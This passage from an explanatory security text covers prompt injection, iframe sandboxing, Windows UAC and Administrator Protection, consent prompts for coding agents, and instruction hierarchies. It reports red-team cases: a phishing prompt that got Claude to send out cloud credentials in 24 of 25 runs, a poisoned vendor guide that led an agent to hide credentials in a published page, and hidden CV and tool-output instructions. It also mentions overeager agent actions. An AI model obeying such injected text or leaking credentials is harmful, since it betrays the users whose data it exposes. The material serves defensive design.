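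The agent is also a deputy, because it works for its user while reading text written by other people. David C therefore treats prompt injection as exploiting an "inherently confusable" deputy. Developers should assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do, and use conventional software to limit those tools.

David C likes a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the powers its user would give the stranger. Unix permissions can't express this rule, because a program's user ID stays the same whatever the program has read.

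In a controlled exercise in February 2026, Anthropic tested the combination of a trusting user and a capable agent on its own staff. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

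File permissions could not have stopped Claude from reading the credentials file, because its process ran as the user who owned the file. Even a mode that shut out every other user on the machine would have allowed the read. The model's own defences did not help either, because they depend heavily on working out what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

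Anthropic concluded that the only defence that holds in this situation is the environment the agent runs in. Controls on egress (outgoing network traffic) can block the upload regardless of anyone's intent, and file system limits can keep the credentials out of the agent's reach. "Only" is slightly too strong, since a more suspicious employee or a refusal by Claude would also have stopped the theft, but Anthropic could not guarantee either.

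All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed. Anthropic reports much lower rates on a prompt injection benchmark, where attackers got past Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts and in 5 to 6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts, but an attacker needs only one prompt that works. When staff discussed the prompt on Slack, the company's internal chat service, somebody pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack and could pick up the instructions. The team added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if one did.

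Other companies also advise users not to rely on their own account to contain an agent. GitHub suggests that people consider a sandbox before letting its Copilot agent use every available tool. Microsoft has gone further and tried Android's fix. *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview of Windows in which each agent works under its own account, with permissions that do not carry over to other agents. This separates the agent from the user by a security boundary that Microsoft has long committed to maintaining.

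The protection depends on which folders the user shares. The agent can ask for access to six: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, turning the feature on gave it read and write access to all six. Later preview versions ask the user by default and keep separate settings for each agent. An agent confined this way should not be able to read a credentials file elsewhere in the user's profile, but it could still leak a tax return from Documents. As of December 2025, Microsoft kept the feature off by default and described it as experimental. Claessens (2026) reported in *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* that a separate product, Microsoft Execution Containers, limits an agent's access to files, apps and the network and had left preview by October 2026.

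An agent with its own identity and none of its user's permissions couldn't edit the user's files, which is usually what the user wants it to do. Anthropic has not decided whether agents should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mix of both.

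## Sandboxed iframes in web pages

A web browser runs programs written by strangers. Unix permissions don't distinguish between those programs, so browsers apply their own rule, based on where a page came from rather than who opened it. The rule matters most when pages from two sources share one screen, as they do in an *iframe*.

### Frames and the same-origin policy

An iframe, or inline frame, is a rectangle in one web page that shows another page. Netscape introduced the first frames in version 2 of its Navigator browser, which it began testing in September 1995. Microsoft soon added inline frames to Internet Explorer. Frames were a layout tool. A site could keep its menu in one frame while the reader browsed in another, or show part of another site within its own.

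The same version of Navigator introduced JavaScript, a language for writing scripts, the small programs included in web pages. Browsers then adopted the *same-origin policy* to limit which pages a script can read. A page's origin consists of its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A script in one page can read another page only if all three match.

Suppose a newspaper at https://news.example shows an advertisement in a frame from https://ads.example. The host names differ, so the advertisement's script can't read the newspaper's page or the cookies that keep the newspaper's readers logged in. If the newspaper served the same advertisement from its own address, the two pages would share an origin, and scripts in either page could read and rewrite the other.

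The policy doesn't protect a newspaper that loads an advertiser's script directly into its page. The browser runs the script with the newspaper's origin regardless of who wrote it, which is another case of ambient authority. Putting the advertisement in a frame from another domain avoids this. Microsoft's *Defense in Depth*, a 2011 post by the Internet Explorer team, lists separate domains among the measures that developers had long used to host advertisements, widgets, forum posts and comments safely. Other developers filtered the content or wrote JavaScript libraries that disabled dangerous functions.

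The same-origin policy is a real security boundary, and Microsoft includes the browser among the ten boundaries it has named for Windows. But the policy only governs which pages can read each other, so a frame from another domain could still be a nuisance or a danger. In *Play safely in sandboxed IFrames*, Mike West, who worked on browser security at Google, wrote that the separation "isn't truly robust". He gave the examples of a framed page that opens pop-up windows, plays video unasked or runs plugins, which were add-on programs with far more access to the machine than a web page has.

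### What the sandbox attribute removes

Developers add the HTML "sandbox" attribute to an iframe to restrict the page inside it. By default, the framed page can't run scripts, submit forms, open windows, load plugins or redirect the tab to another address. The browser also treats the page as coming from an "opaque" origin that matches no other, so the page can't access even its own site's cookies and stored data.

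The developer then gives back individual powers by listing tokens. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, the part of the HTML Standard that defines the attribute, has more than a dozen of them, including these:

| Token | What the framed page gets back |
|---|---|
| allow-scripts | Running JavaScript |
| allow-same-origin | Its real origin, with that site's cookies and stored data |
| allow-forms | Submitting forms |
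| allow-popups | Opening new windows, which inherit the restrictions |
| allow-popups-to-escape-sandbox | Opening new windows without the restrictions |
| allow-top-navigation | Sending the whole tab to another address |
| allow-downloads | Downloading files |

"allow-same-origin" lets a framed page keep its own origin, which the browser would otherwise take away. The name is easy to misread as giving the framed page the origin of the page around it.

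West uses the example of the Tweet button, which websites embedded so that readers could post a link to Twitter. The button ran a script, opened a window, submitted a form and needed Twitter's cookies to identify the person posting. West therefore gives it four sandbox tokens and leaves all other permissions off. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of least privilege and fail-safe defaults.

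A page in a sandboxed frame can't give a nested frame permissions that it lacks itself. If the outer page can't run scripts, the inner page can't either, even if its own frame allows them. A change to the `sandbox` attribute takes effect only when the frame next loads something, and the HTML Standard advises against such changes because they make it hard to work out what the browser will allow.

Chrome supported the `sandbox` attribute from version 4 and Safari from version 5, followed by Internet Explorer 10 and Firefox 17. MDN's *HTMLIFrameElement* reference page dates support across the main browsers to July 2015. Older browsers that didn't recognise the attribute ignored it and showed the framed page with no extra restrictions.

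Unlike chroot, the sandbox attribute was a security feature from the start. Microsoft's researchers had already proposed something similar for sites that combine code from several sources. In Microsoft's *Mashup Developers Get Chance to Romp in Sandbox*, one of them describes a page that can call third-party code while that code can't access the page. People mistakenly expect the attribute to cover more than it does. West and the Internet Explorer team both described it as defence in depth, and West warned developers not to rely on it alone.

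### Content from the page's own site

Suppose a forum lets members upload web pages, stores them at its own address and shows them in sandboxed frames. Its developers want the pages to be interactive, so they add allow-scripts. One page then can't read its stored data, so they add allow-same-origin too. An uploaded page can now run scripts with the forum's origin, so it can access the surrounding page, remove the sandbox attribute from its frame and reload itself without restrictions.

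The HTML Standard warns about this combination, as did an early draft, W3C's *The iframe element* (2011). Firefox also shows developers a warning in its console. Browsers still accept the combination because it is reasonable when the framed page comes from another site. The Tweet button used both tokens, and the same-origin policy prevented it from accessing the surrounding page. The standard gives the example of a map that needs to communicate with its server, where the sandbox is still useful for blocking pop-ups and plugins.

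The sandbox attribute restricts a page only when it is loaded in the frame. If an attacker persuades somebody to open the uploaded page at its own address, the restrictions don't apply. The 2011 draft proposed that servers label hostile pages with a special file type, but according to Microsoft, no browser had implemented this. Microsoft supported having the server send the restrictions with the page instead.

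The HTML Standard now tells developers to serve potentially hostile pages from a separate, dedicated domain. The same-origin policy then protects the main site even when the sandbox is missing. This is sound advice because the sandbox, the weaker mechanism, then supplements a boundary that browser makers already maintain.

### Where a frame can send data

None of the sandbox tokens controls where a frame may send data. A sandboxed page that can run scripts can send a request to any server that will receive it. Even a page without scripts can load images from other sites, and each request gives those sites some information.

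This rarely matters for an advertisement, because a page with an opaque origin can't read the cookies or article around it and so has little to leak. It matters a lot when a site puts private information, such as a chart of a company's sales, in the frame itself.

To limit outgoing requests, a developer needs a *Content Security Policy*, a list of the places a page may load things from or connect to. The browser blocks any request the list doesn't permit. A server usually sends the policy along with the page, but a developer can also write it into the top of the page. The worry with the second method is that an untrusted script in the same page might delete the policy.

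In *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, Willison (2026) tested whether scripts in a sandboxed frame could escape a Content Security Policy (CSP) set in the page's HTML. He ran the tests in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is based on. The scripts removed the policy from the HTML, changed it and replaced the whole document, but the browsers kept enforcing the original policy. Browsers read the policy when they first process the page and don't check the HTML again. The tests did not cover Safari, but they suggest that a developer can restrict a frame's traffic without setting up a separate domain.

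Browser makers treat ways around a content policy as vulnerabilities. Apple's Safari 26.5 update in 2026 fixed 20 flaws in the browser's engine. According to the list 9to5Mac published, more than one of them let a malicious page stop the browser from enforcing its content policy. Apple gave these flaws numbers in the public vulnerability catalogue. The fixes make the browser enforce the policy the developer wrote, even if that policy permits the wrong site.

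### Spectre and shared processes

For years, browsers often ran a page and its frames in one process, so their data shared the same memory. The browser's code kept them apart by refusing improper requests. In January 2018, researchers undermined this arrangement by disclosing a group of processor flaws called Spectre.

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and starting on them early. They discard the results when a prediction is wrong, but the discarded work still affects how quickly later operations run. A hostile program can measure these timing differences and infer what was in memory. The browser cannot refuse access because the program never requests it. Google (2018) warned that a page could use this technique to read passwords and cookies belonging to other frames in its process.

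Google's answer was Site Isolation, which gives each website its own processes so that the operating system keeps the sites' memory separate. Google had been working on it for several years before Spectre and had first used separate processes for frames in 2017, to protect browser extensions. The Register's *Google's ghost busters* (2018) quoted the company's early description of it as an "additional security boundary between websites". According to Chromium's *Site Isolation*, the feature has also defended desktop users since Chrome 77 against a page that has taken complete control of its process.

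This still left a gap for sandboxed frames, because a "site" is broader than an origin. It covers a whole registered domain, so mail.example.com and shop.example.com belong to one site. If a forum showed an uploaded page from its own domain in a sandboxed frame, the browser gave the page an opaque origin but kept it in the forum's process. A Spectre attack by the uploaded page might therefore have read the forum's data, even though the sandbox worked as specified.

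Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* describes the repair, which arrived with version 127 in 2024. Desktop Chromium now moves a sandboxed frame into a separate process from the page around it, provided the frame does not have allow-same-origin. Other browsers offer less:

| Browser | Separate process for a sandboxed frame from the same site? |
|---|---|
| Chrome on desktop computers | Yes, since version 127 |
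| Chrome on Android, with about 2 GB of memory or more | Only if Chrome isolates the surrounding site, as it does for sites where the user logs in |
| Chrome on smaller Android devices and on iPhones | No |
| Firefox | No, the request remains open |

Chrome on iPhones uses WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari. According to Chromium's document, WebKit does not support site isolation, but Apple is working on adding it. *An iframe WebContent process can potentially be shortly suspended on launch* (Vollan, 2026) reports a bug in WebKit's version of site isolation from February 2026, which the developers have since fixed.

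Some of the developers who first asked for sandboxed iframes to run in separate processes wanted speed. In *Process-isolated sandboxed iframes*, Bruant asked Mozilla about twelve years ago to run these frames in parallel with the page around them, calling it a win for web developers. The request still has nobody assigned to it. In Chromium's *OOPIFs and sandbox attribute* (2015), a developer who had seen large performance gains from separate processes asked for the same thing. An engineer on the project advised caution, because Chrome might not guarantee which process a page would end up in. Developers therefore could not rely on a separate process as a security boundary in 2015.

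### Web pages written by a model

Several AI chat products now show small web pages inside a conversation. Anthropic calls its version *artifacts*. A user might ask Claude for a dashboard, and the model writes the HTML and scripts for it. The product has to treat the page as untrusted even though the user asked for it, because the page may run code that nobody has read, and a prompt injection could have influenced that code.

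Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts* quotes members of Anthropic's team, who said in a 2024 interview that the original design used "iFrame sandboxes with full-site process isolation" and strict content policies. The sandbox protects the user's main claude.ai session from the artifact, and the policies limit the artifact's network access.

Anthropic now documents a similar arrangement for the artifacts that its coding agent publishes. Each page loads from a sandboxed address under claudeusercontent.com, a different domain from claude.ai, as the HTML Standard recommends. The page can load fonts from Google and common JavaScript libraries from five named hosts, but nothing from other outside hosts.

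An artifact can also show live data from a viewer's calendar or other connected services. It must declare which services it will use, and claude.ai asks each viewer for permission before the first call. Claude.ai then makes the calls through the viewer's account, so the page never receives a password or access key. This avoids one form of the confused deputy problem, since a viewer can't use the author's access. A button on the page can still post a message or change a record in the name of whoever clicks it.

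Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* reports an outside test of these protections. The company built an artifact that tried to send data to a Pluto server in five ways, and the browser blocked every attempt. Its testers also failed to reach an author's calendar from a colleague's account. This is fairly good evidence that the frame and the policy worked, since Pluto sells AI security services and has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

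Pluto found a weakness in what the model put on the page. The testers hid instructions in a software vendor's guide and asked an agent to follow the guide. In 10 of 85 attempts, the agent copied fake credentials from a local file into a part of the page that does not appear on screen, then published the page. Anthropic's server did not inspect the content. A new artifact is private, so the credentials would reach other people only if its author shared it, perhaps without knowing they were there. A sandboxed frame can't prevent this because it restricts what a page does after it loads, not what the page contains.

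### Tool interfaces and the MCP Apps extension

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications, called *hosts*, to programs that offer outside tools, called *servers*. Servers could originally return only text and structured data. If a server returned data for a chart, each host needed its own code to draw it (Model Context Protocol, November 2025).

The MCP Apps extension lets a server supply a web page for the host to show in the conversation. Salomon, Yosef and colleagues (2025), in *SEP-1865*, set out the specification, which became stable on 26 January 2026. They assume that a server may be malicious, and they place several obligations on the host:

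- It must show every app in a sandboxed iframe.
- If the host is itself a web page, it must put an intermediate frame, called the sandbox proxy, between itself and the app. The proxy must have a different origin from the host.
- It must block connections to any outside domain that the server has not declared. An app that declares none gets no outside connections.
- It must reject an app's request to use a tool that the server has not opened to apps.

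The specification requires the proxy to have both allow-scripts and allow-same-origin, a combination the HTML Standard warns about. The combination is safe here only because the proxy and the host have different origins. A host that served both from the same origin would meet most of the specification but lose the sandbox's protection.

Other safeguards are weaker. Hosts "should" warn users when an app requests access to an outside domain, and they "may" ask for approval before passing on an app's requests. The server also writes its own list of domains, so the resulting policy can contain an honest author's app that has gone wrong, but a dishonest author can declare a domain they control. Hosts can be stricter than the server's list, and probably should be for servers they have no reason to trust.

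The Model Context Protocol project promises more in its documentation than West or Microsoft did for the sandbox attribute. Under the heading "Security guarantees", it states that apps "can't access the parent page, steal cookies, or escape their container". Later on the same page, it says only that the sandbox is "designed to prevent" escapes. The project can require hosts to enforce these restrictions, but it runs neither the host nor the browser, so it can't repair an escape itself. Users depend on each application that supports the extension, including Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, to follow the specification.

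Apps are also permitted to affect what happens outside the frame by asking the host to use tools, send messages and add to the information the model sees. A hostile app might therefore try to influence the model without escaping the frame. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that, even with sandboxing, an app may also display misleading content or use up the computer's processor time and memory.

OpenAI shows tool interfaces in ChatGPT in much the same way, using an isolated iframe with a strict content policy. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guidance for developers says that an interface can't contain further frames by default, but a developer can request permission to embed pages from particular sites. An embedded page follows its own content policy, so the interface's list of approved connections does not restrict what that page sends. OpenAI tells developers to keep the list of permitted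 sites narrow and to include the embedded page in their security review.

Willison recorded a case from September 2025 in which Salesforce had to correct the content policy for its AI agent product. The policy still allowed a domain that Salesforce no longer owned because the registration had expired. Security researchers bought the domain and showed that a prompt injection could make the agent send customer data there, even though the browser enforced the policy correctly.

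## Consent prompts, from Windows to AI agents

Claude.ai asks each viewer for permission before an artifact first uses their calendar. This is a *consent prompt*, a dialog that asks the user to approve an action before it runs. Unlike sandboxes and file permissions, which apply rules written in advance, a consent prompt leaves the decision to whoever is at the keyboard. Microsoft built such prompts into Windows Vista in 2007, and AI agents now use them too, with some of the same problems.

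### What User Account Control was for

Before Vista, most people used Windows as administrators, with much the same power as the Unix superuser, so any program they started could change any file or setting on the machine. Windows also offered *standard accounts*, which can't alter the system, but its setup process steered people towards administrator accounts. Developers came to assume their users were administrators, and many programs needlessly saved a user's data in system-wide folders. These programs often failed under a standard account, which gave people another reason to remain administrators.

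Windows XP itself added to the problem by treating a change of time zone as a change to the system clock, which only administrators could make. In *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, described how this kept companies that had moved their office staff to standard accounts from doing the same for staff who travelled.

Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) to move both people and software towards standard accounts. For an administrator, it works as follows:

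1. When the administrator logs in, Windows creates two identities for them, one with standard rights and one with full rights.
2. Programs normally start with standard rights.
3. When a program needs full rights, Windows dims the screen and shows a prompt with the program's name and, if it carries a digital signature, its publisher.
4. If the administrator approves, Windows starts the program with full rights, which Microsoft calls *elevation*. Otherwise Windows refuses the request.

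A standard user sees a similar prompt but has to supply an administrator's password, which a colleague usually types in over the user's shoulder.

Vista also made it easier to work with standard rights. It created a separate permission for changing the time zone, which ordinary users have by default. When an older program tried to save a file in a system folder, Vista redirected the file to the user's private folder, and the program carried on as if the save had succeeded.

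Microsoft protected the prompt from tampering by displaying it on a separate desktop, where malware in the user's account can't alter it. Malware could still display an imitation, but clicking "Continue" on a fake prompt doesn't give the malware any rights. A fake password prompt is more dangerous because it could capture the password, so Russinovich strongly discouraged companies from using prompts that ask for a password.

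### What Microsoft promised about UAC

Russinovich wrote that elevations "are conveniences and not security boundaries". The prompt identifies the program that will get full rights, but not what the program will do with them. Once running, the program reads settings, loads extensions and opens files, and malware with standard rights may have tampered with any of these. This tampering was easier because an administrator's two identities belonged to one account and shared one *profile*, the user's personal folders and settings.

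Using a different account's password avoids the shared profile. But programs in the same login session still share some memory, so Russinovich didn't consider this a boundary either. He told people who wanted a boundary to use a standard account for daily work and switch to a separate administrator account for maintenance.

In a blog post quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft*, Russinovich said that Vista "makes tradeoffs between security and convenience". Microsoft had left gaps in the barrier around elevated programs so that older software would work and Windows would stay easy to use. The goal was "a world where everyone runs as standard user by default". Much of the security benefit would therefore come from getting developers to write programs that worked with standard rights, because malware that took over such a program would get only those rights.

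Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, gives a slightly different history, in which Microsoft downgraded UAC once it was clear that the design couldn't provide a hard boundary. If so, the downgrade came early, because Russinovich's article about Vista already contains the disclaimer.

Windows 7 made User Account Control (UAC) more convenient by letting some of Microsoft's own programs gain full rights without a prompt, and attackers found ways to misuse those programs. Users could set Windows to prompt them every time, but few changed the default. In January 2026 Project Zero pointed to a public list of 81 ways to bypass UAC, and reported that malware regularly used known bypasses. Microsoft had fixed some of them in major updates without announcing it, but others still worked on the latest version of Windows 11.

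According to Microsoft's current criteria, UAC is meant to prevent unwanted system-wide changes without an administrator's consent. Microsoft still classifies it as a defence-in-depth feature, and does not promise to fix bypasses or pay bounties for them.

### Administrator Protection

Microsoft later tried to build a real boundary. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post on the company's security blog, described Administrator Protection, a new feature whose main aim was a "strong security boundary" between programs with and without full rights. Microsoft intended to make it the default eventually.

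The new feature keeps the prompt but changes what happens after the user approves. Windows runs the program under a separate, hidden administrator account that it creates for that user. This account has no password to steal, and its own profile keeps the elevated program's settings away from malware in the user's account. Windows creates a new set of full rights for each approved program and destroys it when the program ends. Microsoft also removed nearly all the exemptions that let its own programs skip the prompt.

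| | UAC for an administrator | UAC for a standard user | Administrator Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the user approves | Clicks a button | Supplies an administrator's password | Clicks a button, or uses a password, PIN or biometric check |
| Account that runs the program | The user's own | The administrator's | A hidden account linked to the user's |
| Shares the user's profile? | Yes | No | No |
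| Can Microsoft programs skip the prompt? | Some can, since Windows 7 | No | No, with minor exceptions |

In Microsoft's tests, the design fully or partly stopped 78 of 79 known UAC bypasses. Users would see more prompts than before, though many fewer than in Vista.

Microsoft also invited a Project Zero researcher to examine the feature while it was in preview. The researcher found nine ways to gain full rights without the user seeing a prompt. An attack that did show a prompt would not have counted, even though users can't always tell what is about to happen from the program named in the prompt. Microsoft fixed all nine flaws, some before the first release and others in later security updates.

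Five of the nine came from an exception for accessibility software, which Project Zero traces back to Vista. Before Vista, any program on the desktop could control another program's windows, for example by clicking its buttons. Microsoft stopped programs with standard rights from doing this to elevated ones. That would also have stopped screen readers, which some users rely on to read the screen and operate its controls. Microsoft therefore let accessibility programs interact with elevated ones, and let them start without a prompt because a user might need such a program to answer the prompt. To keep malware out, Microsoft required the program to have a trusted digital signature and to be in a folder that only administrators could change.

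Administrator Protection initially kept this arrangement. Accessibility programs ran under the user's own account and profile, but with a status close to that of an elevated program, so they lacked the separation between accounts that the new design depended on. Microsoft had given such gaps low priority under UAC, where they violated no security guarantee. Microsoft's fix keeps the exception for accessibility programs but runs them with a restricted version of the hidden account's rights.

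A developer who turns a convenience feature into a security boundary has to re-examine every exception made before it was one. The exceptions may exist for good reasons, as this one did, so the developer can't just delete them. Past bug reports won't reveal all the weaknesses either. The Project Zero researcher had known for years about the behaviour behind another of the nine flaws, but saw no point in reporting it because UAC wasn't a boundary. The behaviour became practical to exploit only when Administrator Protection changed how Windows handled logins. Project Zero concluded that more rigorous testing during development would have caught many of the older bypasses.

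Microsoft first released Administrator Protection in an optional update in October 2025, but had disabled it by 1 December because of an application compatibility problem. In June 2026 another bypass entered the public vulnerability catalogue. *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10.

Administrator Protection began to return on 27 August 2026, without the promise that Microsoft had originally planned. Microsoft's release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), describe it as "not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft's guide to the feature, *Administrator protection* (2026), carries the same date but makes the stronger claim that the new design ensures "no one can access or tamper with" elevated sessions without authorisation. Microsoft describes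 its official boundaries in almost the same words, so someone who read only the guide could easily mistake the feature for one. The servicing criteria don't list Administrator Protection at all.

Microsoft didn't explain the decision in the release notes, though compatibility probably played a part. In his recorded talk *Windows Security Boundaries*, Russinovich discussed how older applications and the need for a good user experience make boundaries hard to define. Nearly twenty years after Vista, some programs still rely on having administrator rights all the time, or on sharing a profile with their elevated versions. Administrator Protection remains off by default in the latest annual release, and Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) presents it as a way to harden Windows. The separate account should still make attacks more difficult, but administrators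 can't count on Microsoft to fix every bypass.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to change a file, run a shell command or use the network. This gave users a chance to check every step that could do damage, but Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts. Within weeks, Anthropic saw *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

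Users could have reached the 93% figure without being careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. To measure fatigue, one would need to know how often users approve requests they should refuse and how that changes as they see more prompts, neither of which can be derived from Anthropic's overall approval rate.

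Anthropic also found that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Instead of checking each step in advance, they seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise a competent assistant, but the user has to notice the mistake, which becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once. Interrupting also comes too late if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

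Anthropic first addressed this by reducing the number of prompts with a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Claude Code can work inside the sandbox mostly without asking permission, because the sandbox limits where it can write and blocks network access by default. This cut prompts by 84%. People may read the remaining prompts more carefully, but the reduction doesn't show that they do. A careless approval can still matter a great deal, because it can let a command run outside the sandbox.

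Anthropic later added auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's commands in place of the user. The reviewer catches about 83% of *overeager* actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 actions were overeager, the reviewer would miss about 17 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Those are few errors for the time it saves the user, but there is no matching figure for human reviewers, so it isn't clear whether the model does better or worse than the people it replaces.

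Unlike an overeager agent, an attacker is trying to get past the reviewer and can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, matching the reviewer's miss rate, at least one of ten attempts would get through about 84% of the time. The actual success rate may be higher or lower, since the 17% figure comes from overeager behaviour rather than attacks. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer of defence in depth that belongs inside a sandbox and can't replace one. Microsoft also describes UAC as defence in depth.

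### Flaws that came before the trust dialog

A consent prompt can't protect users if the action happens before they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything.

When a user opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. The question is sensible because programmers often download other people's projects to review proposed changes. A project can include its own Claude Code settings, which can contain commands that run automatically. Claude Code read these settings during startup, before it showed the trust dialog, so a hostile project could run its commands before the user had a chance to refuse. In the other two flaws, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the user had accepted it.

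Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet, even though these actions feel local and safe.

Approval fatigue played no part in these flaws, because the user never saw a prompt. They were failures of complete mediation, and Anthropic treated them as vulnerabilities. A developer can promise to ask the user before an action runs, but not that the user will answer correctly. Microsoft made a similar distinction when it agreed to fix ways of bypassing Administrator Protection without a prompt.

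### When a prompt helps

Prompts are most useful when the user has information that the software lacks. For example, the programmer may be the only one who knows whether a folder the agent is about to delete contains the only copy of last month's work. A Windows prompt about installing software is a helpful warning to somebody who wasn't trying to install anything.

The user also has to understand the request. Anthropic considered prompts workable for Claude Code because its typical user is a developer, who can read shell commands and recognise a destructive one. A command is also more informative than a program's name, which is the main thing a UAC prompt shows. But a short command can start a long script that the user hasn't read, much as an elevated Windows program can load files that aren't listed in its prompt.

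An informed user can therefore catch many of an agent's mistakes but is less reliable against deliberate deception, because being able to read commands helps little if the user sees no reason to look closely. In the February 2026 phishing exercise, the Anthropic employee ran a malicious prompt because it looked like an ordinary request from a colleague.

Many people who use agents can't read shell commands. Anthropic built Claude Cowork for general office work and thought it unfair to expect its users to judge a command that finds and deletes a set of files. It decided that limits should be absolute and always on when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user shares and any services the user connects. In the first version, no program outside the virtual machine could grant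 an exception, so a tired user couldn't approve one by mistake.

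## System prompts used as access control

A rule in a system prompt relies on the model's decision rather than the user's, which is what a consent prompt relies on. Most such rules set an assistant's tone, its subject or the format of its answers. But developers also use them to state which records a customer may see, how much money the customer may move or which database an agent must not touch. Conventional software enforces such limits in code. A sentence in a prompt can look like a substitute for that code because it usually has the same effect.

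### How a model processes a rule

Suppose a bank builds an assistant that can make payments and uses the system prompt to instruct the model to refuse transfers above 5,000. A customer attaches an invoice and asks the assistant to pay it. As in Codex, the system prompt, the customer's message and the invoice text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the role labels are tokens too. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate the probability of each possible next token. The server picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the process until it has a complete reply or payment tool request.

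No code in this process compares the invoice amount with 5,000. The rule makes a refusal more likely, but other text in the sequence can make it less likely again.

The role labels can't prevent this, because of how the model combines tokens. A calculation called *attention* determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. It gives every token a score *s* and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

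weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

The attention calculation weights tokens using exponentials, which are never zero, so every token it covers gets some weight, including those in a hostile invoice. Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *AgentSecBench* that markers around untrusted text only add tokens to the sequence. Training can make the influence of the marked text very small, but the calculation does not force it to zero. Zero influence would not be much use to the bank anyway, because the assistant has to read the invoice to pay it.

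Alpay and Alpay distinguish *annotation*, in which the model is asked to respect a limit, from *enforcement*, which changes what the model receives or which actions can go through. They tested both on two very small Qwen3 models. In one test, the retrieved text included another customer's secret and an instruction to disclose it. The models disclosed the secret in 3 of 16 runs with no defence, and in 9 of 16 when they were told, through markers and a warning, to treat the text as data. They never disclosed it when software removed records the customer wasn't entitled to see. In another test, a tool's output included a request for a forbidden action. The models chose that action in 15 of 16 runs with no defence, in 11 with markers, and in none when software deleted it from the output.

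The zeros are close to guaranteed, because a model can hardly repeat a secret it never received. This argument for enforcement doesn't depend on which models were tested. The rise from 3 to 9 is weak evidence that markers backfire, since it comes from a few runs on models far less capable than a bank would use.

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. Developers can try to detect such sentences, mark the CV as data or train the model to favour its instructions. David C thinks all three make attacks harder but none supplies the missing boundary. He is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He suggests that a system that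 can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### The instruction hierarchy and the chain of command

In 2024, OpenAI's researchers proposed a partial remedy called the *instruction hierarchy*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'instruction hierarchy' could make AI models harder to fool*, they traced much of the problem to models that gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and strangers. The researchers ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output, and trained models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflicted. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

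Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the intended result precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest role. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response satisfies both
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, if none does

If a developer asks for answers in English and the user asks for a short answer in verse, the model can satisfy both with a short English verse. If the user asks for an answer only in French, the model can't satisfy both, so it should answer in English.

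OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, turns the hierarchy into a longer *chain of command*:

| Level | Where the instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or system messages | Root rules |
| Developer | The company that builds the application | Root and system |
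| User | The person using the application | Root, system and developer |
| Guideline | Default habits in the Model Spec | Any of the above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, files, the model's own earlier messages | The model should not treat these as instructions |

OpenAI reserves the system role for itself, so the bank's system prompt would be a developer message in this scheme. If two messages are at the same level, the later one takes precedence. A higher-level instruction can give authority to text that otherwise has none, for example when a user asks the model to follow the steps on a web page.

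The Model Spec's chain of command is stricter than the formula about tools. Taken literally, the formula means a model should follow an instruction on a web page unless it conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. Under the Model Spec, the model should ignore the web page's instruction by default.

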